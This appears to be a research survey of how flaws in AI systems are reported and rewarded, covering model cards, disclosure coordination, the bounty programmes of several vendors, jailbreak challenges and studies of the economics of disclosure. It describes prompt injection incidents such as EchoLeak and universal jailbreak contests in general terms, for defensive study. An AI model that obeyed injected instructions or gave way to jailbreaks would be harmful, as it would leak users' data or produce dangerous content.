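The developer first publishes an extended model card, a document that describes the whole system's intent and scope. The intent should include measurable claims. For example, the developer of a malware detector could promise to flag no more than 0.1% of harmless files and miss no more than 10% of malicious ones. The scope lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year. A report then goes through five steps:

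1. The user submits inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced and an explanation of how they contradict the card.
2. The developer checks that these samples support the claim.
3. The developer decides whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the stated intent. It can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds.
4. The user can appeal any rejection to an independent panel.
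5. The panel can examine the developer's confidential data before it rules. If it upholds the report, the developer has to start work on the flaw.

Suppose a user reports that a hiring model rejected 30 qualified women. The developer replies that the model rejects equally qualified men just as often, but can't publish the applicants' files. The panel could read the files and decide whether the user's sample was misleading. In ordinary software disclosure, the user's main recourse would be to publish the accusation and let the public debate it.

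Once the developer accepts a report, an automated system keeps the samples and periodically runs them again. This would catch a flaw that returned after retraining, though not a reworded attack.

Cattell and colleagues modelled the panel on the existing appeals in the CVE programme and on bug bounty platforms. They expect it to have little work because developers and users will settle most reports themselves. The panel would have made little difference to EchoLeak, since Microsoft accepted Aim's report. It could help more with jailbreaks, because it could confirm that a flaw was real and put pressure on the developer without anyone publishing the prompt.

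The weak point is that the developer writes the card. In one of the paper's sample scope statements, the model has no protections and prompt injections are out of scope. That is reasonable for a bare model that other companies will build on, but the maker of an email assistant could use the same statement to dismiss a report of a flaw like EchoLeak.

Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause as a partial remedy. If many people use a general-purpose model for something its card does not mention, such as medical advice, the developer must add that use to the card and accept reports about it. The panel could also recommend temporary protections or public disclosure for a serious flaw outside the card's scope. But the paper does not specify how many people must use a model in a certain way before that use counts as common, and the panel would have no power over a developer that had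 not joined the scheme.

A 2024 exercise at DEF CON, a hacking conference, tested the framework with model cards, statistical reports and an adjudication panel. Longpre and colleagues consider it proof that the approach is feasible. However, the developers had agreed to take part, so the exercise is weak evidence of how a panel would handle an unwilling developer.

### Standard reports, protection and shared routing

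CFD does little to help a researcher who is afraid to test a model or doesn't know whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed three conventions for these problems. Its 34 authors include people from Google, Microsoft and the bug bounty companies HackerOne and Bugcrowd.

Under one proposal, researchers would submit a standard report that identifies the system, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw and any policy it violates. Tags would help the recipient set priorities. The report would also include how often any bad output occurs, so an engineer who doesn't see it in 20 attempts can tell whether that result contradicts the report.

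They also propose two protections for researchers. AI companies' terms often prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and Longpre and Appel explain that a broad reading of these terms can deter useful research. The proposed legal safe harbour would apply unless the company had evidence that the researcher had broken its testing rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) adds that a technical safe harbour would protect researchers from punitive account bans. This second protection matters more for hosted AI than for conventional software, because a researcher loses access to a hosted model if the developer closes her account, whereas she can keep testing her own copy of a document server even if the vendor objects.

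Their most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, including model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would set a publication date for sensitive flaws and consider requests for more time.

Such a centre could have sent Aim's report to the makers of other email assistants in January 2025, about five months before the flaw became public. But this would also have given many more people details of an unfixed flaw, and attackers would have had a strong reason to break into the centre. As a compromise, the centre could tell other vendors the type of flaw and how to test for it, while only Aim and Microsoft have the working attack until the repair is ready.

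### FLARE-AI

In 2026, Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI, a tool for writing and sending reports of AI flaws. Researchers at MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and Hugging Face led the project, and two co-authors work at CERT, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The team compared 12 existing or proposed reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

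They found that many AI researchers did not know where to report flaws, and were especially unlikely to know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. Of the 12 reporting systems, nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the form for MITRE's AI incident database had 53. Recipients of reports said they urgently needed to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only CERT and Google asked. The team found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors.

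FLARE-AI begins with yes-or-no questions. One is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the user to the proper authorities and goes no further, because in some places merely possessing the evidence is a crime. Two other answers determine the type of report and which questions follow:

| | Someone could use the flaw maliciously | No malicious use is likely |
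|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No known harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

People reporting flaws wanted a short form and developers wanted detail, so FLARE-AI's designers made six fields compulsory and the rest optional, with up to 30 in total. The user can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once, in a format their software can read. By default, FLARE-AI does not keep a copy on its servers, which avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws.

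EchoLeak would have been a vulnerability report in FLARE-AI, which picks recipients partly from the products the reporter names. If Aim had named only Copilot, FLARE-AI would have suggested Microsoft and some coordinators, but it could not have worked out which other assistants had the same weakness. Someone would still have had to test for that.

So far, the evidence that FLARE-AI works comes from sessions where security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the designers fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether the system will increase reporting or speed up repairs. Some security researchers warned them that near-identical reports could flood recipients, and an easier form could make that worse.

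### One channel or two?

Companies disagree about whether jailbreaks and harmful outputs should be reported through the same channel as security vulnerabilities. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that acceptance was 71% for prompt injection, 45% for harmful outputs and 27% for jailbreaks.

One argument for separate channels is that an urgent report, such as one showing that an attacker can steal data, may go unread if the security team's inbox also receives thousands of complaints about offensive or mistaken answers. The reports also require different expertise. A security engineer can assess a leaked file, but it may take a chemist to tell whether a jailbroken answer would help someone make a weapon.

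NVIDIA argues that a model is behaving as expected when an attack extracts its training data, so defences such as monitoring users' queries belong in the surrounding system. This is useful advice about where to put defences, but it is a poor reason to reject a report, because the people whose data leaks are harmed either way. NVIDIA also releases models, so it benefits if responsibility falls on the companies that build products with them.

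The main argument for a single reporting channel is that the person who finds a flaw often can't classify it. The same trick might make a chatbot write insults and make an email assistant leak contracts. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media. A company that refuses a report still has the flaw, and it loses its best chance to influence when the details become public.

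A company can address most of these concerns by accepting every report in one place and having its staff sort them for different teams, much as FLARE-AI's opening questions do. It should probably also apply different publication rules to jailbreaks, because people can do little to protect themselves once the method is public.

The CVE programme has to be more selective because it defines vulnerabilities narrowly. Zafran, which sells security products, reports in *No CVE, No Problem* that the programme formed an AI working group in August 2024 to advise on which AI problems qualify. The group's draft playbook, described in CVE Board minutes, covers prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications, not in the models.

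EchoLeak fits this view because its CVE entry names Microsoft 365 Copilot, not the model inside it. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text would normally fall outside the definition. The Board was still seeking clearer criteria and a better way to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits when it discussed the draft.

Counts of AI-related CVEs vary with the definition. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues cited only two for machine learning. Longpre and colleagues repeated that figure in 2026, although the two Copilot entries had appeared by then. Maugeri's *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025) separated attacks on AI itself from flaws in the AI supply chain. Without that distinction, an ordinary bug in a machine-learning library could count as an AI vulnerability.

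Some public databases accept flaws that don't qualify for a CVE number. But Cattell and colleagues point out that these databases do not coordinate disclosure or let vendors reply, so readers may not know whether a developer has fixed a jailbreak, disputes it or has never heard of it.

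## What AI companies' disclosure programmes cover and pay for

In 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined 264 AI vendors' terms for reporting flaws in their products. About 36% had no public reporting channel, 40% paid for valid reports, 16% ran unpaid disclosure programmes and the remaining 8% gave only an email address or similar contact. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI flaws in their terms.

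### The study of 264 vendors

The University of Edinburgh researchers drew their sample from nine lists of AI products kept by the market research firm Gartner, rather than from companies' own claims, because many firms advertise AI that they barely use. For each vendor, they searched the main bounty platforms, the web and "security.txt" files, a standard place for websites to list a security contact. They may have missed a few channels, but an outsider with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too.

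The researchers found 168 policies and sorted the text into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Forty-eight policies mentioned AI flaws. They split the relevant passages into 422 pieces and labelled each one. To check that the labelling was consistent, two researchers separately labelled the same 100 pieces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

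Companies that build models had the best coverage. Only 8% lacked a reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws, compared with 17% of other vendors. Companies that sell data science and machine-learning platforms had the worst coverage, with 68% lacking a channel. The researchers suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. But a company that builds on someone else's model may be the first to hear about a flaw in that model, so it needs a way to receive the report and pass it on.

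A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. The policy for the coding assistant Cursor had no AI-specific rules, for example, but its developer fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. Some of the study's percentages also rest on very few policies. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks represents three of the 11 policies that mentioned them.

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted evidence of a real security impact, and seven considered the behaviour normal for a model. Five said outsiders' findings could not be reproduced reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they had no direct way to fix the problem. Asking for evidence of impact is reasonable, but difficulty in reproducing or repairing a flaw does not make it less dangerous to users.

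Only 33 programmes published what they paid for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for conventional vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional vulnerability.

The policies also fit poorly with the harms that reach the public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported AI incidents the researchers examined, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. News coverage probably exaggerates the mismatch, because journalists notice offensive chatbots more easily than data theft.

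### Five companies' programmes

The study's data end in August 2025, and several large companies have changed their programmes since. OpenAI had told researchers that model flaws were a poor fit for bounties because it could not fix them directly, but in March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty that pays for some of them (OpenAI, 2026). Google started a separate AI programme in October 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and directed researchers to a public bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

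The table compares the main programmes. "Unclear" marks points that cannot be determined from the companies' announcements or the other sources named below. Meta's row comes from the 264-vendor study, so it describes the company's policy in 2025.

| Programme | Accepts | Excludes | Top payment | Safe harbour | Confidentiality | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Reliable prompt injection, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account bans | Jailbreaks | $7,500 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
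| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a biosafety test | Everything else | $50,000 | Unclear | Non-disclosure agreement | None in the July 2026 announcement |
| Anthropic Bug Bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Jailbreaks, harmful output, hallucinations | Unclear | Yes, from legal action | No publication before Anthropic's written confirmation | Unclear |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | Conventional vulnerabilities | $35,000 | Permission to test a designated model | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix | For two earlier tests |
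| Google AI programme | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, prompt injection | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Unclear | Reasonable notice before publication | Yearly totals |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Manipulated answers, leaks of information through the model | Flaws already known publicly | $30,000 in an earlier version | Yes | Unclear | Totals for all products |
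| Meta (2025) | AI flaws, with its own rules for reducing payments | Flaws it cannot reproduce consistently | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The figure for OpenAI's safety programme comes from a news summary, Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives the most Google pays before bonuses, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives the maximum with bonuses. According to its policy on CVE numbers, OpenAI also keeps a public page of confirmed CVEs and credits reporters on request. The page leaves out flaws that never receive a CVE number.

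OpenAI and Google appear to disagree about prompt injection, but the difference may be smaller than the table suggests, because a company can exclude the technique and still pay for reports of its consequences. The 264-vendor study quotes one policy under which a flaw qualifies only if the model's output changes a victim's account or data.

OpenAI accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time. This rule spares engineers from chasing attacks they may be unable to reproduce, but it excludes some serious ones. A hidden instruction that made an email assistant leak a contract one time in ten would not qualify, although an attacker could keep sending it. The attack on ChatGPT Agent that CAISI found in 2025 worked about half the time, so it would have been a borderline case. Ten attempts would not settle such a case, because an attack that works exactly half the time has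 about a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten.

Google's staff also struggle to confirm attacks that rarely work, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. Weighing an attack's success rate against the damage it could do would be a better rule than requiring a fixed success rate.

Companies also pay more for better reports. Microsoft offers $8,000 for a high-quality report of certain severe flaws in Copilot and $2,000 for a poor one. It previously offered $8,000 for a complete report and $800 for an incomplete one. The change makes reporting more worthwhile for someone who has found a serious flaw but can't fully explain it, which happens easily with a model.

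Anthropic's programme is weak on flaws shared across vendors. Under the public policy it published in May 2026, Anthropic offers a discretionary $100 when another company has to fix the flaw. Microsoft, by contrast, now pays for flaws in other companies' code and open-source code if they affect its products, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*. Microsoft's approach gives researchers more reason to look for flaws that could affect many vendors.

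### Why jailbreaks have separate bounties

When Google reviewed its first year of AI bounties, it gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, so the company might never finish fixing them.

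Anthropic and OpenAI avoid these problems in their private bounties by asking for much less. Participants have to get the model to answer a fixed set of dangerous questions using one general method, and a trick that works on only one question does not win the full prize. The company can then compare attempts and pay for the ones that matter most. But it learns little from a test limited to biology about its safeguards against fraud or cyberattacks, which may be weaker.

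The most detailed public results come from two tests of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks.

| | Private test of a prototype | Public challenge, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | Eight days |
| Effort | More than 3,000 hours, by Anthropic's estimate | More than 300,000 chat messages |
| Task | Answer ten forbidden questions with one method | Pass eight levels, each with a dangerous question |
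| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |
| Payment | Up to $15,000 offered | $55,000 paid to four teams |

Anthropic ran the first test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prototype filters refused too many harmless requests, so the company revised them before the public challenge. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that two of the four winning teams passed all eight levels with several jailbreaks. Of the other two teams, one used a universal jailbreak and the other used a borderline universal one.

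The two tests can't show whether the filters became weaker, because the questions, the rules and the filters had all changed, and the second test attracted more people. But the public challenge does show that the earlier failure to find a universal jailbreak was weak evidence that none existed. The 183 participants in that earlier test had spent an average of about 16 hours each, and a determined attacker could spend far longer. Government testers later found universal jailbreaks in versions of the same filters.

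The figures also don't show how long Anthropic took to block the winning methods, or whether variations still worked. Customers could judge their protection better from those details than from the number of chat messages.

Anthropic still runs such bounties but has published less about their outcomes. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 in an invitation-only programme that closed within days, then moved its participants to a new one. The current version, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), has no end date. It gives accepted researchers free access to a copy of the latest model with its live filters and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The page lists the terms but no submissions, payments or repairs.

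OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt made the model answer five biological questions without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this a continuing private programme and doubled the reward, again without reporting how many people had succeeded. The original prize gave participants much less reason to keep looking once someone had won it, though smaller awards were possible. Anthropic's offer to pay for each new method avoids this problem.

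### What payments and report counts can show

Google publishes more figures than most companies. In the first year of its AI bounties, it received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to reduce the risk, a rate similar to that of Google's other programmes. According to heise's *Google*, the company paid $890,000 in AI bounties in 2025, about 5% of the $17.1 million it paid for flaws of all kinds.

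This growth does not show that Google's AI products became safer or more dangerous, because the company had launched more AI features, offered clearer rules and invited researchers to special events. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, one event in Tokyo produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 per report, compared with roughly $360 in the first year. The higher average might mean that flaws had become harder to find, but Google had also invited skilled researchers to look for the kinds of flaw it pays most for.

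Microsoft's totals are just as ambiguous. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* says the company paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, up from $17 million to 344 the year before. The total rose by about 18%, but the average per researcher fell from roughly $49,000 to $36,000. More people may have found minor flaws, or more people may have found the same number of serious flaws between them. The totals cover all of Microsoft's products, so they are even less informative about its AI.

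A company that wanted to measure security could start by counting the flaws that more than one team finds. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in an assistant and a second team, working separately, finds 15, including ten that the first team also found. The second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list, so it may have found about half of all the flaws that exist. If its 15 flaws are half, the estimated total is 30, of which the two teams together have found 25. If the lists had only one flaw in common, the same calculation would give a total of 300, and most of the flaws would still be undiscovered.

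This estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. It also requires someone to decide when two jailbreaks are the same, which is one of Google's objections to paying for them. A company could still compare results over time if it kept the same rules for matching reports.

Repeat reports can also reveal slow repairs. Anthropic warns researchers in its public policy that it will probably close reports about one weakness in Claude Code, its programming assistant, as duplicates. The weakness lets commands run without the user's permission, and the company is working on a broader fix. If Anthropic counted only new, valid reports, the weakness would seem to disappear from the figures while remaining in the product. Companies should therefore count duplicate reports of unfixed flaws separately from flaws that return after a repair.

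Repair time is easier to measure, but few policies promise a fix within a set time. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and then to use its "best efforts" to finish the investigation promptly. An average could also mislead, since OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in one business day while Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak. A useful report on repair times would give the slowest cases as well as the typical one, and would separate fixes to ordinary code from changes to a model.

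An increase in the work needed for each new finding would be the best sign of progress, provided that the company measured that work. Anthropic's top prize rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 in 2026. This may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that companies are competing for the same researchers or worrying more about what a jailbreak could do. A prize is also only an offer, so if nobody wins it, the company pays nothing for the hours that people spent.

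A company could ask all participants, including those who fail, to record their hours, and then report the total hours worked for each new universal jailbreak. It would have to compare people with similar skills and tools, since a researcher with a good automated attack program might do in an hour what once took a week.

### Secrecy, account bans and false reports

Researchers complain that companies may close their accounts for testing safeguards and that secrecy terms keep them from publishing their work. Participants in Anthropic's safeguard bounty, for example, may reveal that they took part, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. They also cannot share the test questions or details of the filters.

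Some of these restrictions have good reasons. The questions concern biological threats, and an explanation of how the filters work could help someone defeat them. A jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed may also still work on another company's model. But that is a reason to tell the other company, which the agreement appears to forbid without Anthropic's consent. Under its public bounty, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities elsewhere. It could make the same promise in the private programme and still prohibit publication.

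The public bounty is more open, but researchers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before telling anyone, and the policy sets no date for that confirmation. Google also requires researchers who want a reward to give it time to fix the flaw. Its stated principle is "we buy bugs, not silence", and it says it does not try to control what researchers disclose. A fixed deadline would protect researchers more firmly than either policy, because they would not have to rely on the company's goodwill.

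Safe harbour promises appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not. These promises can be narrow. Anthropic's public policy rules out legal action against researchers who act in good faith, but Anthropic alone decides who qualifies, and the promise does not mention account bans. Researchers who have not joined the private bounty can email jailbreak findings to the company, but that does not give them clear permission to do the testing.

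A researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts, so companies can't easily tell them apart. If a company never banned anyone who claimed to be testing, attackers would make that claim. Anthropic's private programme partly solves this by giving approved researchers a designated model to attack, so the company knows which accounts to expect. But it also lets the company choose its critics, and rejected applicants don't get the same protection from bans. Researchers who are put off by the terms leave no record, so it is hard to count how many reports the companies have lost.

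False reports are the other main reason for strict rules. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close unverified reports written by AI. The problem extends beyond AI companies. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reports that AI-generated submissions have strained bounty programmes across the industry, and that the global Internet Bug Bounty initiative temporarily stopped accepting reports.

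Requiring researchers to demonstrate a flaw protects staff from invented ones and still allows anyone to publish a real one. The flood of false reports therefore justifies strict standards of evidence, but not permanent secrecy. Researchers also have a reason to go public when companies respond slowly or not at all. The 264-vendor study cites an earlier case in which researchers told several makers of commercial language software that a single invisible character could disrupt their products. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the problem at the time.

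## Whether disclosure reduces attacks, and how AI bug-finding changes the answer

Fixing a reported flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the same flaw. Repairs can also help gradually if a program has so few flaws that each repair leaves attackers with noticeably fewer to find. But if a program has thousands of flaws and attackers rarely find the same ones as researchers, disclosure could lead to hundreds of repairs and barely hinder attackers.

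### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), doubted that looking for security flaws was worthwhile. He considered a researcher who is the first to find a flaw. If she reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, and attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement and break into the machines of customers who haven't installed the fix. If she keeps quiet, there may be no attacks. But an attacker might find the flaw independently and use it in secret. The flaw would then become public anyway, and customers would suffer the break-ins that follow an announcement as well as the secret ones.

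If *p* is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting it lowers the expected cost only when:

*p* × (secret cost + public cost) > public cost

Suppose the flaw in the imaginary document server would cost customers who are slow to install the fix $1 million in total, and secret attacks would cost another $250,000. Reporting the flaw would then save money only if the chance of rediscovery were above 80%. Rescorla expected secret attacks to cause the smaller loss, because only a few attackers would know about the flaw and using it heavily would soon reveal it.

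He estimated *p* using ICAT, a US government database of vulnerabilities. If researchers were using up a program's flaws, they should find fewer as the program aged. He found no clear decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in software, he found a significant decline only for those from 1999. If the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, two people will almost never find the same one.

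His most optimistic analysis, which did not correct for several known biases, suggested that researchers found half of a program's flaws in roughly three years. Even then, keeping a flaw secret had an advantage, because people would rather suffer a loss later than now. If losses a year away count for 3% less than losses today, discovery by an attacker would have to cause at least 12% more harm than an open report before reporting made sense.

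Rescorla's argument depends heavily on his assumption that researchers find flaws in random order. Another engineer objected on a mailing list that other people very often found the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question and needed more study. If everyone looks in the same places with the same tools, attackers may be likely to find a particular flaw even in a program that contains thousands of others.

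Rescorla's conclusion also changes if a vendor can install a fix everywhere before announcing it. He mentioned this exception in a footnote, but it now describes most AI products. Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers before it published EchoLeak, so the announcement gave attackers nothing to use against Copilot. When disclosure does almost no harm to the public, even a small chance that someone else will find the flaw justifies reporting it. Some risk remains because attackers could still try the published method on competing assistants.

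### Do flaws run out?

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), reached a different result with better data. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. Vulnerability databases often list only recent versions as affected, which makes old flaws look new, so the two researchers used the source code's saved history to find when each flaw had entered it.

Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 62% of which were already present in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. By the end, researchers had found about two-thirds of the old flaws, according to an estimate from a statistical model. But progress was slow, and the median old flaw went unreported for at least 2.6 years.

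This shows that flaws can become scarcer, but OpenBSD was a favourable case. Ozment and Schechter chose it partly because, if even its flaws had not declined, there would have been little hope for software whose developers cared less about security. The decline they found is weaker evidence about ordinary products than a lack of decline would have been.

Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for vulnerabilities, and reports also fall when researchers lose interest. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A count of fixes may therefore reflect available labour as much as the remaining flaws.

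In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with age, but later developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. Disclosure should therefore help most in software that changes slowly. In a product that gains a lot of new code every month, developers may add flaws as fast as researchers remove them.

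AI models fit this second description, since developers frequently retrain or replace them. The supply of jailbreaks seems especially hard to exhaust, since UK AISI has repeatedly found universal ones. A defence that makes every new jailbreak harder to find could therefore prevent many more attacks than blocking jailbreaks one at a time.

### Faster patches and fewer attacks

Disclosure might also help by making vendors release patches faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment when a vulnerability was public as when only the vendor knew about it.

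The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the researchers' data and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. A simple plot can mislead, because people may publish minor flaws and report dangerous ones in private. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that vendors patched flaws that exposed or altered data faster than flaws that only made a system unavailable. A fair comparison has to account for such differences between flaws, as Arora and colleagues tried to do.

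The economic case for a deadline depends on this pressure. A vendor pays for the repair, but its customers suffer much of the harm from an attack, so the vendor has a reason to take longer than they would like. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that sets a deadline and a vendor that responds to it. In this model, the public body can do better by keeping the flaw secret for a limited period, short enough to hurry the vendor, than by publishing it immediately or keeping it secret permanently.

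A faster patch does not prevent an attack until customers install it, and publication informs attackers as well as customers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) therefore counted attacks directly in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* They searched records from 14 honeypots for attempts to exploit 328 vulnerabilities during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Honeypots are computers that researchers set up to attract attackers, and attacks on them are easier to identify because they have no legitimate users.

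Publishing a vulnerability without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per machine per day. Releasing a patch for a vulnerability that was already public removed about 0.48 attacks. Patching a secret vulnerability added about 0.25, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was available and 40 days when one was not, which suggests that attackers learned from the patches.

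These estimates are fragile. Almost all of the 0.74 comes from the first three of eight comparisons, and each of those three is too noisy to distinguish from no effect. Another analysis of the same data compared each vulnerability with itself at different stages, and in it, patching a public vulnerability appeared to raise attacks by 0.17 a day instead of lowering them. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities, so a few heavily attacked ones could easily sway the results.

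Honeypots also record attempts, not losses. If most customers have installed a patch, attackers can make twice as many attempts and still break into fewer machines.

*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012) later studied two years of alerts from the networks of real organisations. It examined programmes that buy vulnerabilities from researchers and pass them privately to vendors. Vulnerabilities handled this way were less likely to be exploited than others, and attacks on them were fewer and spread more slowly.

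*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared full disclosure with more limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks began earlier and reached more of the potential targets, but the total number of attacks did not change. Limited disclosure seems to have given defenders more time but not deterred attackers.

Both studies support private reporting over immediate publication, although the flaws reported privately may have differed in kind from those published immediately. Neither study shows whether reporting flaws prevents more attacks than staying silent. Researchers can search old records for attacks on a flaw once it becomes public, but the data leave out flaws that nobody reports.

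The evidence on bug bounties is about the cost of finding flaws. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 Chrome reports, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox reports. These reports made up about a quarter of the vulnerabilities each company fixed in its browser. Each programme cost about as much as employing one security researcher, who would probably have found far fewer flaws. The bounties were good value for finding flaws, but the study did not measure attacks.

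The US agency CISA tries to get fixes installed faster by publishing a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Federal agencies must fix the listed vulnerabilities by set dates. The security company Bitsight reported in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed vulnerability and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. Listing may explain only part of the difference, because a vulnerability under attack also attracts news coverage and urgent warnings from its vendor. Even 174 days is a long time to leave a vulnerability unfixed when attackers are known to exploit it.

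### How often two people find the same flaw

The chance of rediscovery also determines the risk of keeping a flaw secret while the vendor repairs it. If *c* is the chance that someone else finds the flaw within a year, and that chance is spread evenly over time, the chance that someone finds it during a 90-day embargo is:

1 − (1 − *c*)^(90/365)

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND, 2017) estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of a private collection of secret vulnerabilities each year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated a yearly rate of 15% to 20% from more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in widely used software. The table below adds an illustrative rate of 80% for a world in which many people search the same code with similar AI models.

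| Length of embargo | 5.7% a year | 20% a year | 80% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 2% | 12% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 3% | 18% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 5% | 33% |

At the RAND rate, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, which hardly justifies rushing a repair. At a rate of 80%, the same cut lowers it by about 20 percentage points.

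The two studies probably differ because they examined different kinds of flaw. RAND's collection belonged to people who wanted working attacks that would stay secret, so it may have contained unusually obscure flaws. Herr and colleagues looked for duplicate reports in popular products that many researchers test. Not every rediscovery leads to an attack, because the second finder may be a friendly researcher. But attackers don't report the flaws they find, so both studies could miss those rediscoveries.

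The assumption that the risk is spread evenly over the year is also doubtful. In Herr and colleagues' data on Android, about 20% of vulnerabilities had a second finder within 90 days, and the share rose little in the following month. The 90-day share is about four times what the formula gives for a yearly rate of 20%. Several researchers may examine the same new feature or try the same new technique at once. If so, the early weeks of an embargo are the most dangerous, and a flaw that no one else finds in those weeks may stay secret for a long time.

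### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had models of similar ability.

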